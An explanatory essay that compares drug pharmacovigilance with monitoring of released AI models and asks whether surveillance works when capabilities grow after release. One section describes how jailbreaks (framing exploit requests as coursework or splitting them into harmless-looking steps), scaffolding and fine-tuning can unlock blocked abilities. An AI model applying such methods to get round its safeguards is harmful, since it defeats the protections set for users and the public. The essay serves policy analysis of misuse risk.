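# Drug Safety Surveillance as a Model for AI: The Problem of Capabilities That Grow After Release

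## How drugs are watched after approval, and what can change in a released AI model

Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of reports and health data to find harms of medicines already in use. Regulators rely on it because they approve a drug after a limited number of patients have tried it, and far more people then take it. Many people now propose something similar for AI models. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that under a possible executive order, future AI models would go through a process and be released after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", as Goldman reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Hassett was responding to Mythos, a model from the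 AI company Anthropic that could find and exploit security flaws in software.

The order President Trump signed on June 2 is much weaker than that. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers whose models pass a classified threshold of hacking ability may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A clause in the same section disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical draft less than two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive difference was that the draft allowed 90 days.

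Hassett was talking about tests before release, but drug regulators also monitor drugs after approval, and some people in AI policy support similar monitoring for AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a reporting system for adverse events, meaning harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. They argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and they thought existing regulators could address much of what was reported. The June order does not include such a system, although in May the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that cover assessment both before and after deployment.

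A drug's molecule and pharmacology stay the same after approval, but people keep finding ways to make a released AI model do more, and some of those people intend harm. Given this difference, how much of what regulators do for drugs would work for AI models?

### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the patients who take it, and n patients take it in a trial. The chance that the trial produces no cases of harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. If there are no cases, the 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

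If no one in a trial of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, the upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in such a trial at all, but if a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer it.

Many trials are smaller than that. Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues reported, in work covered by The Hospitalist, that most pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. A trial of that size with no cases cannot push the bound below 1 in 333. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues examined medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010 in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013). They concluded that too few patients had been studied to evaluate the safety of medicines meant for chronic use.

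Even when all the trials in a drug's development are pooled, they can miss a large increase in a harm that is rare without the drug. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of 6,000 patients followed for six months each, or 3,000 person-years. If none of them develops liver failure, the upper bound on its rate is 1 per 1,000 person-years. If the ordinary rate is 1 per 100,000, the data rule out only an increase of more than a hundredfold, so a drug that multiplied the risk by fifty could still show no cases in the trials.

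The rule also assumes that later patients face the same risk as trial patients. Later patients may be older than those in the trial or take the drug for much longer, and doctors may prescribe it off-label, for conditions the regulator never assessed.

### From a single report to a change of label

Surveillance usually starts with a spontaneous report, in which a patient, doctor or manufacturer tells the regulator that someone fell ill after taking a drug. They don't have to prove that the drug caused the illness, and many such illnesses are never reported.

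Reports then go into a pooled database, such as the European Union's EudraVigilance. In the United States, the FDA moved its drug reports to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on March 11, 2026. The FDA said it had been receiving about 6 million reports a year, covering vaccines, medical devices, cosmetics and animal food as well as drugs.

Staff search the database for signals. A signal is a pattern in the data suggesting that a product causes a harm not previously known, strong enough to investigate. One common tool for the search is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It compares the share of one drug's reports that concern a given event with the same share for all other drugs. An invented case:

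| | Reports of the event | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under study | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The event makes up 20 of the drug's 200 reports (10%) and 100 of the 10,000 reports for all other drugs (1%), so the ratio is 10.

With small counts a high ratio can arise by chance, so analysts also compute a confidence interval. For the numbers above, the formula in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) consultation draft *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006) gives the standard error of the ratio's logarithm as the square root of 1/20 + 1/100 − 1/200 − 1/10,000, or 0.234. The 95% interval therefore runs from 6.3 to 15.8. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. The invented drug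 easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 137. The EMA draft uses nearly the same thresholds and states that no gold standard exists for them. Lowering the thresholds catches more real harms but can overwhelm staff with false alarms.

This calculation does not include the number of people who took the drug. The ratio measures reporting, which can create a false signal or hide a real one. If a drug is given to sicker patients, their illness may appear in the reports as its side effect. A signal can also disappear when another drug in the database generates many reports of the same event. If those reports raise the comparison group's count from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in 10,000, the ratio falls from 10 to 1, though nothing about the drug under study has changed. The EMA draft calls this masking and warns that the absence of a statistical signal does not exclude an association.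 For similar reasons, regulatory guidance that Hammad and colleagues cite advises against using spontaneous reporting rates to state how common a side effect is.

So people have to sort the signals that the calculation produces. When Evans and colleagues tried the method on British data from 1996 to 1998, the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports produced 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and 13% probably came from the disease under treatment. The remaining 17%, roughly 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The EMA lists the steps of the European procedure as detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action.

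Assessment often needs a follow-up study, because only a study with a proper comparison group can separate the drug's effect from that of the illness. For instance, depression raises the risk of suicide, and doctors are more likely to prescribe antidepressants to the severely depressed, so a crude comparison makes the drugs look dangerous whether or not they are. European regulators can call for more data from the manufacturer, including a post-authorisation safety study, according to the EMA's *Signal management*. In the United States, Congress ordered the FDA to build a national system that would draw on a wider range of health-care data, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* attributes part of the pressure for this to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that left the market in 2004 because it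 raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

At the end, the regulator may find that the drug is not associated with the harm and close the file. Otherwise, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, it can require a label change, impose or revise a risk management program, suspend or end marketing, or gather more data. The FDA publishes potential signals every quarter while it is still evaluating them, and cautions that listing a drug does not mean it has concluded that the drug has the risk.

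### How often surveillance finds something

The usual estimate is that about a third of new drugs have a safety event after approval. It comes from *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), which followed all 222 novel therapeutics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 183 were conventional pharmaceuticals and 39 were biologics (medicines that come from living cells or organisms). Follow-up ran to the end of February 2017, a median of 11.7 years. The researchers counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and FDA safety communications. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32.0%).

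Of the 123 events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals, so in nearly every case the drug stayed on sale with new safety information. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were more frequent among psychiatric drugs (3.8 times the rate of others), drugs with accelerated approval (2.2 times), biologics (1.9 times) and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision (also 1.9 times). The count includes only harms that somebody noticed and the regulator acted on, so it doesn't measure all the harm that drugs cause.

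A newer count is lower. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) applied much the same definition to 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 and found actions on 130 of them, or 23.2%. The median follow-up was 12.1 years, so shorter observation can explain at most part of the gap. The researchers examined whether the wider powers that Congress gave the FDA in 2007 had made a difference. Among drugs with an action in their first five years on the market, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years before the law to 1.8 after it. But across all the drugs, the time to a first action did not differ significantly before and after the law once the researchers had accounted for the drugs' characteristics.

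The share also depends heavily on what one counts. According to *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, 69.2% of the rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018 had at least one safety-related label change, but only 14.5% had a severe one, which meant a boxed warning, a suspension or a withdrawal. The molecules had not changed since approval, so surveillance was detecting risks that had been present all along.

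### Jailbreaks, elicitation and new weights

An AI model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model, are its closest equivalent to a drug's molecule. Even if a company never changes the weights after release, what people get out of the model may still change a good deal.

One reason is that developers block some of what their models can do. Their safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests and sometimes filtering its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards. For example, a model that can write code to exploit a flaw in a web server might refuse a plain request, but write the code when a user presents the job as homework for a security course or splits it into a dozen steps that each look harmless. The model had this ability at release, and a tester could have measured it on a version without the safeguards. The jailbreak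 gives users access to the ability, and once someone posts the technique, others can use it until the developer finds a way to block it.

Elicitation means getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. A model may try to write exploit code, with no safeguard in the way, and fail. A user can then put it in a scaffold, which is software around the model that plans steps, calls tools and feeds results back to it. This lets the model run its code, read the error message and try again. The user can instead use more inference compute, the computing done while a model works on a task, for example by having it make many attempts. If one attempt in fifty succeeds and the attempts are independent, a hundred attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The user needs a way to tell success from failure, but with exploit code that can be as easy as running it.

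In this example, the model's weights are unchanged, but its user can now nearly always complete a task that the model nearly always failed before. A model's effective capability is what it can accomplish with the best methods, tools and computing budget that its users have at a given time. It can keep rising after release, by amounts that vary a great deal from task to task. This rise is harder to test for than a jailbreak, because testers can remove the safeguards before a test to see what the model does without them, but they cannot use a scaffold that nobody has written yet. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model doing and what better elicitation would show.

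Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the weights, so they are no longer the ones the developer tested. It is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Somebody else might fine-tune the same model on compliant answers to the requests it used to refuse, until it stops refusing. The result is much like that of a jailbreak, and a person who reads a report of the harm may be unable to tell which took place.

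Providers alter weights as well, whenever they replace a model with an updated one, and they sometimes keep the product's name. A drug database has a way of handling a similar difficulty: under the EMA draft, analysts could compute the reporting ratio by active substance, by trade name or by formulation. Reports about an AI model that carry only the product's name would put the cases of two different models into one cell of the table. A ratio of 10 might then mean that the new version is far worse and the old one harmless, with no way to see it from the total. (A provider can also tighten or loosen a filter from one day to the next and leave the weights as they were, which changes what users can reach but not what the model is able to do.)

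Fine-tuning and updates change a model's weights, while jailbreaks and elicitation leave them as they were. Changes to the weights are easier to fit into a system based on drug regulation. A company that alters a medicine's active ingredient has to seek approval again, and a rule for AI could treat new weights the same way, at least where a regulator can learn that they exist. But when a user writes a better scaffold, the developer has done nothing that could trigger a new review.

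### Hosted and open-weight models

Where the weights are kept determines who can make these changes and who can see them. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it text and receive answers without holding the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which Bommasani and colleagues listed among the frontier models as of March 2025, were hosted this way. A provider can keep records of use, put filters around the model, close accounts, or withdraw the model from everyone. It can also restrict access from the start, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it let only a small group of companies use Claude Mythos at first. Users of a hosted model can still jailbreak it and build scaffolds around it. They can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service, in which case the provider receives their training data.

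The provider of a hosted model can count every request, which gives it one advantage over any drug regulator. Regulators use the proportional reporting ratio as a workaround because their databases don't show how many people took a drug. But the provider can't see what users do with the code or text after they receive it.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 3.3 from the same list. When someone runs such a model on private hardware, the developer gets no record of it. Filters outside the weights are absent unless that person installs them, and fine-tuning can remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights. The developer may later publish a version with better safeguards, but anyone with a copy of the old one can keep using it.

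## The view that surveillance needs a product that stays the same

Drug regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients because all of those patients took the same molecule. On one view of the comparison with AI, the rest of the surveillance system depends on this. If people keep changing a model, or keep finding ways to get it to do more, the reports from its first year describe something that few people still use, and few reports of harm in that year are poor evidence that there will be few in the second.

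### The molecule as the regulated unit

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the conditions that have made drug regulation workable and ask whether the most advanced AI models meet them. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA. One condition is a regulated unit that everyone can identify. For drugs, this is the molecule, more than the company that sells it. US law helps define the unit by requiring any drug under study to have investigational new drug status, so the regulator knows from the start which substance the trial results concern.

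Carpenter and Ezell point out that the experiences of thousands of patients with a drug or hip implant can be combined only if both the product and the experience are comparable. When a regulator receives a report about an AI system, it has to work out which other systems the report applies to, which becomes harder the more the systems differ. Reports filed under one product name may already cover two versions of a model, and users add many more variants when they fine-tune it or build their own scaffolds.

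People anywhere along the distribution chain can make such changes. A pharmacist normally hands over the tablet that the factory made, but a company that builds a service on someone else's model may fine-tune it, connect it to tools, and add or drop filters. Each of these steps can change the risk, and it becomes hard to define when a modified system is a new one that needs its own review. Carpenter and Ezell also doubt that these companies could test as thoroughly as the original developer, since the companies have less money and expertise and often cannot see the developer's proprietary information.

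The paper supports this view only in part. It is mainly about approval and treats surveillance after release as secondary. Some of the difficulty of a changing product applies only to approval, since a regulator that only collects reports doesn't have to decide whether a modified model counts as new. But surveillance does need comparable data. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk, rather than the changing product. AI has no equivalent of the set of measurements that drug reviewers use to look for liver damage.

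They also do not claim to have shown that such regulation cannot work, and write that "nothing in this section should be construed as an impossibility result" about their list of pitfalls. American drug regulation began with medicines already on sale. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect and remove them, and review before marketing came only in the 1930s. AI regulators might likewise learn gradually which risks they can measure, partly from incident reports. But the paper acknowledges that the most severe harms may be hard to recover from if they happen while regulators are still learning.

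### Attempts at misuse and their chance of success

A regulator could solve part of the pooling problem by requiring every report to give the exact version of the model and the software around it. But a separate statistical argument applies even to a hosted model whose weights never change and whose provider counts every use.

The hazard rate of a product is the chance of a given harm per use, or per unit of time in use. Past data describe the future only if the rate is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time. When people cause the harm on purpose, the rate at time t is the product of two quantities:

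h(t) = a(t) × q(t)

Here a(t) is the share of uses that are attempts at misuse, and q(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the methods known at time t. A new jailbreak or a better scaffold raises q(t) even though the weights stay the same. A political crisis could raise a(t) without any technical change.

Suppose people use a model 10 million times without a harmful event. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on h is 3 in 10 million. But if 1 use in 100,000 was an attempt at misuse, there were only 100 attempts, and their failure puts the 95% upper limit on q at about 3%. The other 9,999,900 uses, such as letters and homework, provide no information about q. If someone then publishes a method that raises q to 50%, the next 10 million uses will include about 100 attempts and produce about 50 harmful events, some 17 times the three that the old limit implied.

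A longer record would not have helped, because all the earlier attempts had failed with earlier methods. After a billion uses without an event, the limit on h would be 3 in a billion and the limit on q would be 0.03%. The new method would still produce about 50 events in the next 10 million uses, nearly 1,700 times the number implied by the limit on h.

The share of attempts can change as well, alone or together with their chance of success:

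| Situation after 10 million quiet uses | Attempts as a share of uses (a) | Chance of success (q) | Events expected in the next 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate consistent with the record | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 3 |
| A new method appears | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50 |
| Attempts become 100 times as common | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 300 |
| A new method appears and attracts ten times as many attempts | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 500 |

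### What software engineers already knew

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on a similar problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a long run without failure can justify in software that, for example, controls an aircraft. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about what the rate is. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t without a failure is then

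t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some period without failure therefore has a 50:50 chance of running for the same period again without failure. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. By the same formula, if an AI model has been used 10 million times without incident, there is a 91% chance that the next million uses will also pass without incident, but only a 50% chance that the next 10 million will.

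This holds only while the pattern of use stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini called the standard techniques for predicting reliability "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation", which work if the future resembles the period of observation. Strictly, they argued, reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so nobody could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid, but said they would now put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a reliability claim, given doubts about the assumptions behind it. They were writing about accidental failures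 in systems whose users want them to work. Misuse gives more reason for doubt, because some users are trying to change the outcome.

Later work found a way to adjust test results for a change in the mix of demands on a system. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, considered systems that face several classes of demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in various emergencies. If the mix in service differs from the mix in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate is multiplied by at most the largest ratio of a class's frequency in service to its frequency in testing. In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure give a limit of about 1 in 1,000, but only six of those tests (0.2%) came from the rarest class. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, the ratio is 51. An exact calculation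 puts the new limit at about 4%, some 40 times the original.

Running 300 extra tests on the rare class in advance would have kept the limit to little more than twice the original. The equivalent for an AI model is to have testers attempt misuse. If 3,000 attempts all fail, they put an upper limit of 0.1% on q, however rare real attempts are. This protects against a rise in a but not in q, because the calculation assumes that the system's chance of failing on each class of demand stays fixed, and the testers can only try the methods they know.

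Even the 100 attempts in the example may provide much less evidence than the rule of three assumes, because it treats them as independent and people copy one another's methods. Suppose the attempts used only five methods, each of which either always works on this model or never does. The record then contains only five independent trials, and since all five failed, the upper limit on the share of methods that work is 45%. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the same assumption in the testing of a nuclear plant's safety system. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, they concluded that it can make assessments "extremely optimistic", because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass extensive tests without failing.

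### Attackers who wait and learn

The formula for h also omits a link between its two factors, since people may decide whether to attempt misuse based on how likely they think they are to succeed. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes this objection to a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. In one of its examples, the chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when it reaches a threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often. A quiet period may then mean only that attackers are waiting, and a new method would bring more attempts as well as more successes, as in the last row of the table above.

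Brown and Cox concluded that conventional risk assessment suits earthquakes and tornadoes, which strike at random, but not opponents who study their options first. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show that the two factors can change together but not how often they do. In one, better information even lowers the risk, because an attacker who learns beforehand that every available plan will fail does not attack. Strong safeguards on an AI model might discourage some people in the same way.

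Data on ordinary software suggest that attackers' learning matters. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. For each release, they compared the time until the first exploitable flaw was disclosed with the time from the first to the second. If such flaws came to light at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer in about half the releases. It was longer in 431 (62%). The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Ordinary bugs, by contrast, are found fastest just after release.

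Clark and colleagues attributed the quiet period mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software, and found that releases that reused old code had shorter quiet periods. Slow adoption might also explain part of it, since fewer people would look for flaws in a program that few had installed. The risk was often higher after the first quiet months than during them, but the typical increase was much smaller than the 17-fold jump in the worked example. These were also flaws in conventional programs.

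### When past use is still good evidence

A record with no events is still useful if we can limit how fast the event rate grows. Suppose a stays the same and q can grow by at most a factor g from one period to the next. If n uses in this period produced no events, this period's rate is at most 3/n, so the next period's rate is at most 3g/n. With g = 2, the 10 million uses without an event limit the next period's rate to 6 in 10 million. To cover a jump in q from 3% to 50%, g would have to be about 17. If a can also grow, g has to cover the growth in the product of a and q.

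Without new data, the limit rises quickly. If q can double in each period, a regulator who relies on the same record for ten periods must multiply the original limit by 1,024, which gives about 3 in 10,000. Each new quiet period restarts the calculation, but older data count for less, at a rate that depends on g. If the hazard rate can at most double per period, it was at least half today's rate one period ago and at least a quarter two periods ago. An endless history of quiet periods is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two periods of data about today's rate. The general sum is g/(g − 1). With g = 10 it is 1.11, so all the earlier periods together add only about a tenth to the evidence from the current one.

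Aviation has a precedent for assessing safety one period at a time. Flight tests might cover about a thousand flights before an aircraft type enters service, while the Airbus A320 series has flown more than 62 million, so the tests cannot support a claim about the type's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification needs only enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying, and that flights in those months provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

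Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculated how much confidence such evidence justifies for self-driving vehicles. If assessors start out 90% sure that a vehicle has no dangerous design faults, a period without accidents justifies at least 94% confidence that a future period five times as long will also be accident-free. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only a 1 in 6 chance of avoiding accidents for that long. But the 2021 result holds only if the vehicle and the way it is used stay the same, or if someone shows convincingly that any changes do not reduce safety.

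Past evidence can lose much of its value even when a change has probably not made things worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has operated through the winter and now faces summer in the same city. The car stays the same, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's deliberately cautious method, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. An assessor of a released AI model has little reason to believe that misuse will be no worse in the next period, because people who have a method that works will keep using it until someone blocks it, and others may find better ones. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify a figure for g.

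Surveillance may also work when a capability jumps unexpectedly. Suppose 1 use in 100,000 is an attempt and half of all attempts succeed. On average, the first success then comes 200,000 uses into the next 10 million. If the provider blocks the method within another million uses, there will be about six successes instead of 50. Waiting for three cases, the minimum that Evans and colleagues set for a drug signal, would take about six attempts.

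This works only if the events are visible and the first ones are tolerable. If one success in ten comes to light, about ten will have occurred by the time anyone notices the first. A provider could accept that delay if people were using the model to write spam, but if a single success could kill thousands of people, even immediate detection would come too late.

Whether surveillance can work for a product that changes is an empirical question. The answer depends on how much the capabilities of released models grow and whether anyone can put a reliable limit on that growth before release. It also depends on whether monitoring detects misuse by people who are trying to hide it, and whether anyone can withdraw or repair the model after the first cases appear and before many more follow.

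## The view that drugs are not fixed in use either

On a second view, the contrast between drugs and AI models is exaggerated. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but its effects depend on the dose, the route, the patient, the other drugs in the patient's body and what the person taking it is trying to achieve. Doctors, manufacturers, drug users and even bacteria later change some of these. Drug regulators have therefore never worked with a stationary hazard rate, but surveillance has still been useful to them. If that is right, people changing how an AI model behaves is no reason to give up on surveillance for AI.

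### New uses and new combinations

Doctors in the United States often prescribe approved drugs off-label. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* applied a broad definition of approved use and still classed 25% of Americans' prescription uses as off-label. In 54% of uses there was a contraindication, a condition or circumstance in which the drug's label advises against using it. Only 33% of uses were for an approved purpose and free of contraindications.

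Off-label use appears to carry more risk on average than approved use. In 2016 Tewodros Eguale and colleagues published a study of about 46,000 adults in Quebec, whose doctors recorded electronically why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it. Patients had 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months on off-label prescriptions and 12.5 on approved ones. After adjustment for other differences, the off-label rate was 44% higher. But when strong evidence supported an off-label use, the rate did not differ significantly from that of approved uses, so the excess came mainly from poorly studied uses.

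Not every study finds a difference. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of approved ones led to an adverse reaction at an Italian children's hospital. But the odds of a reaction rose with the number of off-label drugs a child was taking, to about 6 times for two drugs and 15 times for three. The last figure is very uncertain (95% interval 2.8 to 87), and children who need three off-label drugs are probably sicker to begin with.

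Surveillance databases record these uses poorly. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* found that only 3.5% of 20,854 reports of adverse reactions in German children and adolescents between 2000 and 2019 explicitly mentioned off-label use. In the Italian hospital, 32% of prescriptions were off-label. The two groups of patients differ, but many people who report a reaction probably name the drug without saying what it was for.

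Two drugs that are tolerable separately can also be lethal when taken together. In 1993 a Japanese company began selling sorivudine, an antiviral for shingles. Within weeks, 15 patients who were also taking cancer drugs of the fluorouracil family had died. Gut bacteria turn sorivudine into a compound that disables DPD, an enzyme that breaks down about 80% of a dose of fluorouracil, according to *Fatal 5-Fluorouracil Toxicity With Hyperammonemic Encephalopathy, Lactic Acidosis, and Pneumatosis Intestinalis*. A patient's total exposure to a drug is the dose absorbed divided by the rate at which the body clears it. If DPD stops working and the other routes continue as before, clearance falls to a fifth and exposure rises fivefold, as if the patient had taken five times the prescribed dose. This can happen even though neither product has changed since its maker tested it.

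No regulator can test every combination. A thousand medicines make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. But knowing the mechanism makes the problem far smaller. Anyone who knows that a drug disables DPD can predict trouble with the whole fluorouracil family without testing each pair. Japanese researchers have used this effect on purpose. *5-FU Metabolism in Cancer and Orally-Administrable 5-FU Drugs* describes the cancer drug S-1, which includes a substance that inhibits DPD.

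### A new stabilizer in Eprex

Manufacturers sometimes change a product after approval too, even when the active ingredient stays the same. Epoetin, which kidney patients take for anemia, is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. One brand, Eprex, had been on sale in Europe since 1988. Its maker had stabilized it with albumin from human blood, but replaced the albumin for fear that it could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, according to *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation*. The new stabilizer, introduced in 1998, included polysorbate 80, a common additive.

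Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the marrow almost stops making red cells. They had formed antibodies to the drug that also neutralized their own erythropoietin, which left them dependent on transfusions. Doctors had reported only three such cases in the first years of epoetin treatment, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives rates for 1998 to 2003 of 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years on Eprex and at most 0.2 on the other brands. More than 90% of affected patients had been taking Eprex.

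Even at the highest of these rates, a new trial of the changed product would probably have missed the problem. In a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year, the expected number of cases would be 0.45, and the chance of seeing none would be 64%. Surveillance found the problem, helped by other companies' sales of unchanged epoetin, which gave investigators a comparison group. *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* records that in 2002 European authorities told doctors not to inject Eprex under the skin of kidney patients.

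That was about four years after the change. The cause is still not entirely clear, but *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes two hypotheses. Polysorbate 80 may have drawn substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these may have provoked the immune system. Or the new formula may have been less stable in heat. The maker switched to coated stoppers, and the condition became rare again.

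This case helps defenders of the comparison with AI. A company changed its product to make it safer, kept the name, and caused a harm that nobody had predicted. Regulators traced the harm to that one brand and acted before they knew the mechanism. AI providers take the same risk as the company did when they update a model.

### Opana ER and the needle

Opioid painkillers are a harder test than Eprex. The makers of Eprex and the patients who took it meant no harm, but some people who take opioid painkillers deliberately try to defeat the manufacturer's design.

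The FDA approved Opana ER, an extended-release tablet of the opioid oxymorphone, in 2006 (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2018, *Opana ER (Oxymorphone)–Induced Thrombotic Microangiopathy*). Each tablet held many hours' worth of the drug, and people were crushing and snorting it to get all of the drug at once. In 2012 the manufacturer, Endo, replaced it with a tablet that was harder to crush, and many users then switched to injecting.

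Only about a tenth of a swallowed dose of oxymorphone reaches the bloodstream, so injecting the same amount can deliver up to ten times as much. *Intranasal Pharmacokinetics of Morphine ARER, a Novel Abuse-Deterrent Formulation* gives low absorption by mouth as the reason people are more likely to inject extended-release oxymorphone, morphine and hydromorphone.

Within months of the change, people in Tennessee who had injected the new tablets fell ill with a condition resembling thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, in which clots form in small blood vessels and use up the platelets. The disease is often fatal without treatment. State investigators compared the patients with people who had not fallen ill. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* reports an odds ratio of 35 for injecting reformulated Opana ER, with a confidence interval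 from 3.9 to 312. Tennessee alerted other health departments on August 23, 2012, the FDA issued a statement on October 11, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warned doctors on October 26.

Those warnings came quickly, but the tablets stayed on sale. In January 2015 health officials in Indiana began investigating 11 cases of HIV in a rural county that normally had fewer than five a year. Most of the people infected had shared syringes to inject oxymorphone. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports that the state had diagnosed 135 people by April 21. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to take reformulated Opana ER off the market, citing the shift from snorting to injecting. The agency had never before sought to remove an opioid from sale because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed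 the following month.

This is the closest case to a jailbreak among those involving approved medicines. A safeguard blocked one way of using the product, and users found another that was more dangerous. Surveillance picked up the change within a year. But the FDA didn't ask for withdrawal until nearly five years after Tennessee's first alert, although the manufacturer was known, the product was legal and the agency had authority over both.

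### Bacteria that adapt

The bacteria that an antibiotic targets change over time. Those that survive treatment pass on their resistance, so an antibiotic that cured nearly everyone when the regulator approved it may fail many patients ten years later. Health authorities expect this and have set up separate surveillance for resistance.

The United States has had such a program for gonorrhea since 1986. Every month, clinics in several cities send samples from infected men to laboratories, which test which antibiotics still kill the bacteria. Among heterosexual men, the share of infections resistant to fluoroquinolones, then a standard treatment, rose from 0.6% in 2001 to 6.7% in the first half of 2006. In April 2007 the CDC stopped recommending fluoroquinolones for gonorrhea.

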